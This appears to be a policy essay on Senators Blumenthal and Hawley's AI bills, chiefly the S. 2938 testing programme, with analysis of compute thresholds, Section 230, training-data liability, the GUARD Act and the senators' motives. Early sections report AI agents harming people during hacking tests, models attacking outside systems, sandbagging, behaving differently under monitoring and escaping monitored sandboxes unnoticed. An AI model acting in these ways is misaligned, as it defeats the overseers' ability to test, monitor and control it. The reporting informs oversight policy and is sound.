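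This is a poor record, but it doesn't show that the department would lose the weights. The SolarWinds attackers got into business networks, and the department could store weights on classified systems instead. It might not need its own copy, because the bill only lists what the Secretary's requests "may include". Testers could work on the developer's computers. The foundation also concedes that AI companies' own security sometimes fails. Still, every extra copy is another target for thieves, so Congress should at least add rules on storage.

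The tests themselves can cause harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests, after it gave the agents internet access to make the test realistic. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

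AISI reported that, in a separate case, a setup mistake made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, but did no damage. AISI was an experienced tester by then, whereas the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up its programme.

### Capable models below the threshold

Better algorithms can make models more capable without a matching increase in training compute, so some high-risk systems might fall below the bill's threshold, as Biometric Update noted.

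*Distillation* shows how this can happen. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model picks up many of the larger one's abilities. Suppose the larger model has a trillion parameters and took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the bill covers it. It writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and the developer uses them to train a model with 50 billion parameters:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴

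This is 3 per cent of the threshold. Writing the text would take about another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token, but the total would still be less than a quarter of the threshold. The small model would cross the threshold only if the department also counted the training of the large one, and the bill doesn't specify whether it should.

Later training seems to count towards the threshold, but developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. That uses computing power after training, so that computing power probably would not count.

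Supporters could reply that a company with a distilled model usually owns the larger model too, which the department would have tested. This is a fair answer for a company's own models, but not when it distils a competitor's model by asking it millions of questions. A second threshold based on ability would catch more of these cases. Sam Altman preferred that approach in 2023, but it would require reliable tests just to decide which models to test.

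### Models that never leave the company

MIRI complained about internal use because it argued that superintelligence could threaten everyone even before a company deployed it. The complaint looked more practical after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since the ban on deployment does not cover models that a company keeps internal.

House members from both parties cited the attack in a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in a letter for more examination of models before companies deployed them, "both internally and externally".

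Congress could extend the ban to internal use by changing the definition of "deploy". But this would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Someone has to run a model to test it, and AISI's experience suggests that a government tester can lose control of one too. Security rules for tests, including those the companies run, might do more good.

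### How long the tests would take

The bill sets no time limit for an evaluation, which may not matter much for some tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's experts once needed only minutes to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a newer generation of models. A few hours would hardly delay a release. However, a full evaluation would cover many other dangers, and the increase suggests that tests get slower as safeguards improve.

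A tester may also have to stop work, as AISI did in 2026. British companies did not have to wait, because AISI's testing is voluntary. A similar pause at the Energy Department would either block every new model above the threshold or let developers release models the government had not tested, depending on what "participate" means.

A deadline would solve most of this. Congress could, for example, give the department 60 days and let the developer release the model if the testers had not finished. Developers might release some dangerous models this way, but the bill as written would let them do so anyway.

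### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves in much the same way after release. In December 2025, AISI found that models could deliberately do badly in tests when told to, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

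The evidence a year later was more worrying. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that help people catch bad behaviour by AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one finding was that models sometimes behaved differently when they were being monitored.

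Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is hiding something, but models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without showing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

AISI also had models try to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, or restricted environments, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The researchers had asked for the escapes and used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figures measure the model's ability to escape, not how often it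 would do so unprompted.

The Energy Department would have more reason to trust a test that found a dangerous capability than one that found none. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent clearly has that ability, but poor instructions could mean either that the model lacks it or that it is deliberately underperforming.

Access to the weights would help testers, who could retrain a copy of the model to do its best at the task or study its internal calculations for signs of deception. Neither method is certain to work, but both are much better than only asking the model questions. The bill's critics worry most about the provision granting this access, because the weights could be stolen, but it is also the provision most likely to make the tests informative.

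Even good tests will miss some dangers. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI wanted the government to also collect reports of harm after a model's release, because testing beforehand "is not enough", Biometric Update reported. The annual updates to Congress would provide a little of this information. The senators could restore the framework's incident-reporting requirement without bringing back its licensing requirement.

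### Open-weight releases

The department could examine an open-weight model before its release, but nobody could fix or recall the downloaded copies afterwards. Some would probably need fixing, because the UK government reported that AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested by December 2025.

The department's inability to block a release therefore matters most for open-weight models. Congress could require developers to wait a few weeks between getting the department's report and publishing the weights. This would give a responsible developer time to reconsider, and Congress or another agency a chance to act, but it would not stop a developer determined to publish.

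Foreign developers would be harder to control. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that anyone suing a Chinese company that only puts a model online must deliver the legal papers under an international convention, which is especially slow in China. The department could have similar trouble collecting its fines. The foundation supports requiring foreign developers to appoint a US legal representative before offering AI products in the country. This would help with companies that want American customers, but not with anonymous developers.

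### Supporters and critics

The bill's main supporters were groups that worry about advanced AI. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the bill "a welcome show of bipartisan support" after a year in which Congress had debated whether to do away with AI rules. MIRI valued it as a first step that would build the government's technical skills and set a precedent for compulsory evaluation. MIRI wanted the Secretary's plan to also cover how the United States could check that other countries were not building superintelligence.

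By September 2026 some of these supporters wanted much more. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory, independent and transparent audits. S. 2938 would not set binding standards or make the results public, so people would have to rely on the department's account of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

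The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the bill from the start. Its *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that compliance would take time and money that companies could otherwise use to stay ahead of foreign rivals. It also quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That is an overstatement, because the bill might let a Secretary delay a model but not veto one.

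## The pair's other AI bills

Besides S. 2938, Blumenthal and Hawley have written at least three narrower AI bills together. One would deny AI companies the legal immunity that online platforms have, another would let people sue companies that train AI on their data without permission, and the third would ban companion chatbots for minors. None would create a regulator or a testing programme. All three address subjects that are in the 2023 framework but not in S. 2938.

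### Section 230 and the words of a chatbot

Section 230 distinguishes between people who say something and companies that pass it on. Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a plumber stole her jewellery. The plumber can sue the customer for defamation but not the site, which only hosted her words. If the site had made up the accusation itself, Section 230 would not protect it.

How this applies to chatbots is less clear. If someone asks a chatbot about the plumber and it invents a theft, the accusation was written by the model, not a customer. The sentence may appear nowhere in the model's training data, so the answer looks like the company's own speech. The statute also treats anyone who helps create or develop content, even in part, as one of its authors.

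A company could reply that its model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. This argument is weak when the model has made something up, but more convincing when a chatbot accurately summarises a newspaper article that turns out to be false, or corrects the spelling in a user's own post.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023 to settle whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. The bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), would waive the immunity for "claims and charges related to generative artificial intelligence". Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers already doubted that the immunity covered works created by AI, and that the bill strengthened their argument. The announcement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to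 Protect Consumers* (2023), gave deepfakes of real people as an example of harm from AI.

The bill would not by itself make a company liable. The plumber would still have to prove defamation, and someone with a different complaint would need another legal claim. But the phrase "related to" is broad, and Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* objected that a company using AI could lose its protection for someone else's speech and then face long, expensive lawsuits.

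### Cruz's objection

S. 1993 went to the Commerce Committee, which did not act on it. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to take the bill out of the committee and pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

Opponents had expected this, and two days earlier TechFreedom had organised a letter warning Senate leaders that the bill "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation". The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). Techdirt had heard that no Democrat was interested in objecting.

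The Congressional Record (2023) has the whole exchange. Hawley mostly talked about children. He described the death of a user after a chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. He said that 58 per cent of children had used generative AI in the past year, and that almost 30 per cent had used it to deal with anxiety or mental health issues. Hawley argued that parents could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder, and should be able to sue an AI company on the same terms. He also stressed that the bill contained no regulation or new standards.

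Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, complaining that the committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or marked it up. He also worried about competition with China. American AI start-ups had attracted more than $38 billion in investment that year, over 14 times as much as Chinese ones, and he did not want to risk that lead by "unleashing trial lawyers" on the whole industry.

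Cruz called Section 230 too broad, but he wanted narrower changes, like a law on websites that profited from sex trafficking, which had 70 Senate cosponsors and only two votes against. He thought repealing large parts of Section 230 would lead to more censorship, and preferred to remove immunity only from companies that stifled speech.

Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once suggested letting people sue big technology companies instead of trying to micromanage them. Cruz said he was still open to this, but only in a "focused, targeted way".

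Hawley exaggerated when he said the companies were "absolutely immune" for anything they did. Section 230 protects only against liability for other people's content, and it protects small websites and individual users too. He also said that every company witness he had asked that year had denied that Section 230 covered their AI. If they were right, the bill would change little for an ordinary chatbot. It would mainly affect mixed cases, such as a platform whose AI tool edits a user's post, and those needed the most careful drafting.

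That makes Cruz's request for a committee review reasonable. But neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sat on the Commerce Committee, so they could not arrange one themselves. ProPublica's *S.1993* (2023) lists the referral to that committee as the bill's latest major action. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

### A right to sue over training data

On 21 July 2025 the two senators introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, S. 2367. Hawley had held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted works less than a week earlier, according to IPWatchdog's *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Aims to Rein in AI Companies’ Use of Copyrighted Works* (2025). Axios (2025) noted that Congress was considering data and copyright while regulating AI itself seemed "like a distant goal".

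The U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would make it a federal *tort*, a wrong that the victim can sue over, to collect, use or sell a person's data without their express prior consent. The bill also covers training AI on copyrighted works. AI companies often argue that copyright law's "fair use" exception already allows such training, so a separate claim based on consent could be valuable to authors.

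According to PolicyRisk's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, a successful plaintiff would receive their actual losses, three times the profit from the misuse, or $1,000, whichever is largest, and the court could add punitive damages and legal fees. Suppose a company trained a model on a novel without permission, depriving the novelist of a $400 licence fee and earning the company $200. The loss of $400 and three times the profit, $600, are both below $1,000, so the novelist would get $1,000 before any punitive damages or legal fees.

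The $1,000 minimum would probably matter most, because it is hard to work out how much of a model's profit comes from one book. One award of that size would matter little to a large developer, but 100,000 successful plaintiffs would cost it at least $100 million.

The bill would invalidate private arbitration clauses agreed before a dispute, so companies could not use them to avoid these lawsuits. It would also leave stronger state laws in place, according to AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025* (2025). In the announcement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Blumenthal said consumers needed legal tools of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

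S. 2367 went to the Judiciary Committee, where both sponsors sit. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) still listed that referral as the bill's latest action.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, S. 3062, specifies some of the "strict limits" on generative AI involving children that the framework had asked for. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 28 October 2025 with Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and two Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and Chris Murphy of Connecticut. Parents of children who had killed or harmed themselves attended the press conference, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

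The bill would ban *AI companions*, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, for anyone under 18. Every chatbot would have to tell users of all ages that it is not human and has no professional credentials. The bill would also make it a crime for companies to let their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. Covington notes that the prohibition applies to companies that act "knowing or recklessly disregarding" the danger, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a company wanted the harm.

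A company can keep minors out only by checking every user's age, so adults would have to prove theirs too. Civil liberties and privacy groups criticised the bill's wording as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The bill gained supporters quickly. By December 2025 its sponsors ranged from Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican from Arkansas, to Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Covington later counted 17 cosponsors. On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0. Hawley said the vote came despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

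Senator Katie Britt immediately urged the leaders of both parties to help pass the bill quickly in the full Senate, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### Bills with other partners

Hawley has also written AI liability bills with other Democrats. Blumenthal's best-known technology bill with another senator, the Kids Online Safety Act, is mainly about social media.

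| Bill | Senators | What it would do | Furthest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Hawley and Durbin | Treat AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them can bring product liability claims | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Announced on 29 September 2026 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blumenthal and Blackburn | Require online platforms to protect children | Unanimous committee approval in August 2026 |

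Reporters disagreed about whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill by early October. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* only that they planned to.

Their bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's September 2026 hearing that such laws can be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors may need to prove intent, Roll Call reported. The bill sets different tests for operators and developers, as 葉 (2026) explains in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known,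 that its agent could hack and it did not take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the test for developers might work, although a new criminal law could not apply to it retroactively. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they might have some. The dispute would be over whether its test environment was a reasonable precaution. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and make developers and deployers liable for serious injuries or deaths from AI-related cyberattacks even if they had been careful.

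Murphy said executives could face prison. That threat might make companies more careful, but the government would act only after an attack, whereas S. 2938 would require testing before release.

### Which bills moved

The table compares the five proposals that Blumenthal and Hawley wrote together.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Furthest stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 framework | A new regulator that issues licences | Never became a bill |
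| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | An end to one defence against lawsuits | Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor; no committee vote |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | A new right to sue | Referred to the Judiciary Committee |
| S. 2938 | A compulsory testing programme | Referred to the Commerce Committee; not law by December 2026 |
| GUARD Act | A ban on a product for minors, and new crimes | The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 |

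Only the GUARD Act got through a committee. It protects children, which nearly every senator wants to do, and prosecutors could enforce it without a new agency. Other bills that advanced in 2026 also dealt with specific harms. In June the Judiciary Committee approved a bill requiring platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes of real people, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). In August another Senate committee approved four child safety measures, some covering chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

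Popular subjects also attract competing bills. In June 2026 John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed their own chatbot rules for children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). That month the House passed a separate child safety package by a large majority. Several senators called it "toothless", and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences between the chambers left the outcome unclear. Even passage by the full Senate may not be enough. The Senate passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reported that Blumenthal was getting the bill through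 committee again in August 2026.

Five proposals are far too few to show why one did better than the others. The most useful comparison is between the GUARD Act and the training data bill, since the same two senators introduced them three months apart and both went to the Judiciary Committee. But the GUARD Act had more sponsors at the start and the support of bereaved parents, and it did not threaten developers' access to training data. Any of these differences could explain why it advanced.

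The Section 230 bill failed even though Hawley devoted much of his speech to children. It faced a much harder test than the GUARD Act because one senator could block it. The GUARD Act needed only a majority in committee, and its 22–0 vote there does not mean that all 100 senators would let it pass without objection.

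## Why a Democrat and a populist Republican worked together

Blumenthal and Hawley rarely vote the same way when their parties disagree. Political scientists often measure the distance between members of Congress with *DW-NOMINATE*, a statistical method that uses recorded votes to place each member on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Members who often vote together get similar scores.

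Akashic's profile *Richard Blumenthal*, which draws on the academic database Voteview, gives the senator a score of −0.43 for the current Congress, more liberal than 87 per cent of the Senate. Akashic's profile of Hawley gives him a score of 0.82, more conservative than 95 per cent. The gap of 1.25 is over 60 per cent of the scale.

Both senators also vote reliably with their parties, according to PolicySoup's *Richard Blumenthal* and the site's profile of Hawley. ProPublica's *Votes Against Party Majority by Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.)* and *Votes Against Party Majority by Joshua Hawley (R-Mo.)* compare each senator with his party's average in an earlier Congress.

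| Measure | Blumenthal | Hawley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DW-NOMINATE score, current Congress | −0.43 | 0.82 |
| Votes with his party, current Congress | 97% | 95% |
| Votes against his party's majority, 2019–20 | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| Party average for such votes, 2019–20 | 11.0% | 3.9% |

Blumenthal was a typical Democrat by this measure. Hawley broke with his party about one and a half times as often as the average Republican, but not always to side with Democrats. On 1 January 2021, for example, he voted to uphold President Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, while most Republicans voted to override it.

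These figures count only votes, so they leave out almost all of the two senators' work together. S. 2938 has never had a Senate floor vote, and Kuttner noted that the Senate has not taken up most of Hawley's bipartisan bills. A senator can therefore write many bills with the other party and still look almost entirely partisan in these figures.

### The panel they shared

The simplest explanation for the partnership is that the two senators led the same subcommittee. They published their framework in their first year leading it, which fits this explanation. A joint framework was also more likely to attract attention than one from Blumenthal alone.

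Their posts on the panel, which they held from 2023 to January 2025, don't fully explain the cooperation, because it began earlier. In May 2019, Hawley's first year in the Senate, he introduced a bill with Blumenthal and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to ban video games from selling "loot boxes" (random prizes) to children. In March 2020 the two joined Lindsey Graham and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, in introducing the EARN IT Act, which was meant to narrow Section 230 protection for platforms that host child sexual abuse material. Neither bill became law.

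Blumenthal and Hawley also worked together more productively after they lost the panel. Three of their four joint AI bills date from 2025, and Solender reported that in September 2026 they were still writing together to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938.

Blumenthal and Hawley sat on two full committees together, so they had many chances to talk. The shared panel probably explains the form of their 2023 work, a series of hearings followed by a broad outline, better than it explains why they wanted to work together.

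### Lessons from social media

The two early bills suggest that the senators also worked together because of their experience with social media, which both had spent years trying to regulate with little success. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by saying that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and now had to act on AI before the risks became real.

Hawley gives a similar account in angrier terms. In a September 2025 speech, he described smartphones, social media and their algorithms as a twenty-year transfer of power, all of it "from us to them". Section 230 links this concern about platforms to the senators' work on AI, because both men had tried to narrow its protections for platforms before they tried to remove them for AI.

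Both senators also started from a concern about harm to children. Hawley said in the speech that protecting children should be "our lodestar" when writing rules for AI. Hawley (2026) retold the story of Adam Raine in *Hawley Op-Ed*, a June 2026 essay for the online publication The Free Press. Adam, who was 16, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, who allege that the chatbot encouraged him, had testified to Hawley's subcommittee.

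This history helps explain why the senators moved so early on AI, but not why these two in particular worked together. Regret about social media is widespread in the Senate, as the lopsided 2024 vote for the Kids Online Safety Act showed, but most of the senators who voted for that bill have not cosponsored S. 2938.

### Two former attorneys general

Before joining the Senate, both men had sued companies on behalf of the public as state attorneys general. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who has written many bills with Hawley, told Kuttner that she first noticed him when he was attorney general because he did things that were "surprisingly populist".

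The experience shows in the framework and in their bill on training data, which would both let victims sue.

But attorneys general also sue the federal government. Hawley joined a case seeking to overturn the Affordable Care Act and filed four lawsuits against Obama administration environmental rules. The job may have strengthened his distrust of federal regulators as much as his distrust of companies.

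A background in law enforcement does not reliably produce the same politics. Ashley Moody, a Republican and former Florida attorney general, attended Hawley's September 2026 hearing on AI agents. She asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting, but Roll Call reported that Hawley's Republican colleagues there mostly stayed closer to the president's position. Blumenthal and Hawley's law enforcement experience seems to have influenced which remedies they chose more than whether they wanted to confront the industry.

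### Hawley on work, God and transhumanism

Hawley gave the fullest account of his reasons at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025, less than four weeks before he introduced S. 2938. He mainly criticised *transhumanism*, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. He compared its followers to Gilgamesh, the king in an ancient Mesopotamian epic who searches for a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent.

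Hawley argued that the United States rests on the worth of the "common man" and that transhumanists have contempt for ordinary people, especially those who do physical work for a living. He quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took the phrase "a few of us" as evidence of that contempt.

Hawley believed the country rests on the common man's liberty. He thought AI would take that liberty away by putting millions out of work and giving more power to people who already had too much, and he concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

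Hawley's argument is weakest where it links the AI industry to transhumanism. Some prominent technologists hope to live forever, but many people who build AI do not. Hawley dealt with this by arguing that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", which makes the claim almost impossible to disprove. He did not need the claim, because his worries about jobs and concentrated power would be just as serious without it.

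His proposals ranged from familiar to radical:

- reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, entering into contracts and advising on critical medical treatment
- give people property rights in some of their data, and repeal Section 230 completely
- make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine
- have the government inspect all frontier AI systems
- set technical standards to protect children, and consider age checks for chatbots
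- leave states free to regulate AI while Congress decides what to do

Several of the proposals in Hawley's speech became joint bills with Blumenthal. But Hawley devoted only one sentence of the long speech to government inspection, the basis of S. 2938. He mentioned superintelligence as an industry ambition and did not warn that an AI system might escape human control. The speech therefore explains the bill's concern with labour markets much better than its provisions on scheming and loss of control.

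Senator Hawley's office published excerpts from the speech in *ICYMI* (2025). They include the passages on the common man, job losses, children and God, but not the one on inspecting frontier systems.

Hawley has kept work at the centre of his case since then. In Compact's interview *Josh Hawley We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, he ranked the loss of meaningful, paid work first among AI's dangers, because he thinks people cannot be free citizens without personal independence. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, he rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, arguing that paying a man to do nothing would make the man's problem worse.

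Hawley's language also became more religious. At a gala in June 2026, he said that "artificial intelligence will not choose moral liberty" if left to itself (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026). He described decisions about AI as a test of the country's covenant, a moral bond that each generation has to renew. He made much the same argument in *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, published in First Things, describing a choice between a freedom that protects workers and children and a freedom for the strong to take what they can.

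In the June essay, Hawley wrote that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". That seems to conflict with his bill, S. 2938, which would rely on government scientists to test models that few voters or senators could judge for themselves. He could answer that the experts would only report to Congress, which would make the decisions. That division of roles may be one reason he was comfortable leading a testing bill after saying so little in favour of a licensing agency in 2023, although he has not said so.

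### Blumenthal on untested products

Blumenthal's reasons are more conventional than Hawley's, and his public statements on the joint bills are much shorter. He mostly treats AI as a product that companies sell before checking it properly. In his statement on S. 2938, which Axios quoted, he said the bill would put a federal body "on the lookout" for threats. A consumer protection lawyer might argue for inspecting cars or medicines in the same way, and the argument doesn't require a theory of human nature or a view on transhumanism.

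Blumenthal also takes catastrophic risks seriously. He asked about dangerous capabilities at the 2023 hearings, and in their September 2026 letter he and Hawley urged Congress not to wait much longer to address "frontier AI risks".

Blumenthal and Hawley are closer on jobs than their styles suggest. In May 2023 Blumenthal told Sam Altman that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution displacing millions of workers. Hawley would add that work is a calling from God and that AI companies want to rule, but both senators could support the same clause on labour markets.

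S. 2938 is broad enough to cover both lost jobs and AI models that escape human control, so neither senator had to give up his main concern or persuade the other to rank the dangers in the same order.

### Can opposites vote alike?

*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) examines a pattern that looks similar, in which people at opposite ends of a political scale respond in the same way for conflicting reasons. For example, a very liberal senator might oppose a moderate spending bill because it spends too little, and a very conservative one because it spends too much, while the senators in the middle support it.

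Standard methods of scoring legislators handle such votes badly. They assume that the chance of a "yes" always rises, or always falls, as one moves from left to right. In a simple version, a senator at position *x* votes for a bill with probability

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

where *b* is the point at which a senator is equally likely to vote either way, and *a* sets how sharply the probability changes. No choice of *a* and *b* can give a high probability in the middle and a low one at both ends. The method may therefore treat two extreme members as moderates because they keep voting with people on the other side.

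The two researchers instead used a model in which support depends on how far a senator is from the bill, in either direction. If a bill sat at 0.1 on the DW-NOMINATE scale, Blumenthal would be 0.53 away and Hawley 0.72 away, so both might vote no. A moderate at 0.2 would be only 0.1 away and would probably vote yes. (The scores come from a different method, so this is only an illustration.)

Other researchers had designed the model in 2000 for survey questions. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery developed a better way to estimate it and applied it to a survey, Supreme Court votes and the 2019–20 Congress. The model fitted the data better than standard methods did, and its results more closely matched what observers knew about the people involved. When nobody behaved in this way, its results were almost the same as those of the usual approach, according to *Ends Against the Middle*.

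The finding shows that political opposites can agree without either moving towards the centre, but it doesn't fit Blumenthal and Hawley very well. It concerns people who join to oppose something moderate while wanting opposite things. The senators' goals were compatible, since both wanted outside testing and wanted people to be able to sue companies. Sponsors of a bill also have to agree on more than its opponents do, including definitions, penalties and an agency.

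The pattern fits some of the senators' opponents better than it fits the senators. The American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity both opposed their Section 230 bill, though the two groups disagree on many other issues.

A more likely explanation is that attitudes to large technology companies don't divide neatly along left-right lines. Touchberry (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally favour heavier regulation, but that lawmakers disagree widely even within their own parties. Hawley's level of distrust of big technology firms might be close to Blumenthal's and far from Ted Cruz's.

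### Ambition and its costs

Hawley has a lot to gain from this issue. In January 2026, Axios described his campaign as a bet that child safety, fear for jobs and rising costs could turn Republicans against big technology companies. A month earlier, he had warned that his party's advantage with working-class voters was "at risk", according to Everett.

The Republicans then lost badly in the November midterms. Hawley and Cruz each used the defeat to promote his own economic programme, and both looked likely to run for president, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *GOP 2028 Hopefuls Clash Over Party’s Economic Direction* (2026).

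Kuttner, who writes from the left, called Hawley "a populist when it's easy". His best evidence is Hawley's record on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In May 2025 Hawley wrote that cutting Medicaid would be morally wrong and politically suicidal. He then voted for a budget package with about $1 trillion in cuts, after winning a delay to some of them and more money for rural hospitals. He later introduced a bill to prevent the cuts.

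By this standard, an AI bill that never reaches the floor is also easy, because it gives its sponsor publicity without forcing him to vote against his president. At the June gala, hours after Trump signed an order on voluntary AI testing, Hawley attacked the industry and its political allies but was "careful not to criticize the president", according to a Dispatch report republished by American Compass.

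Axios reported that Hawley's willingness to break with the president has lost him some goodwill at the White House. He was also one of only three Republicans to vote against a cryptocurrency bill that the industry supported, so he sometimes takes an unpopular position when the vote counts. Ambition probably affects how he presents his views on AI and how far he will push them. It explains the views themselves less well, because he was investigating Google before he reached the Senate.

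Blumenthal risks less within his own party, where AI regulation is more popular. Since January 2025 he has also needed a Republican sponsor for a bill to have much chance in a Republican Senate. The partnership has more drawbacks for other Democrats, because it gives Hawley, a possible presidential opponent, some bipartisan credibility. Lindsay Owens, who runs a progressive think tank and testified at one of Hawley's hearings in August 2026, told Kuttner she was worried that Democrats "may be outflanked" on AI pricing.

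### Friendship or a shortage of Republican allies?

Hawley has repeatedly written similar bills with other Democrats, working with Dick Durbin on defective AI products and with Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents. This suggests that his partnership with Blumenthal did not depend mainly on a personal bond.

Hawley also works across party lines on other subjects. Kuttner counted nearly a dozen bills with Warren, including one to break up large health care companies, and others with Bernie Sanders on credit card interest and Peter Welch on drug prices. The House passed a bill Hawley wrote with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, to speed up union contract negotiations, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

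Hawley seems to look for partners one issue at a time, and to find most of them among Democrats because few Republicans share his economic views. Matt Stoller, an antitrust campaigner who admires him, told Kuttner that a Republican who goes after Wall Street needs allies. The same applies to a Republican who goes after Silicon Valley.

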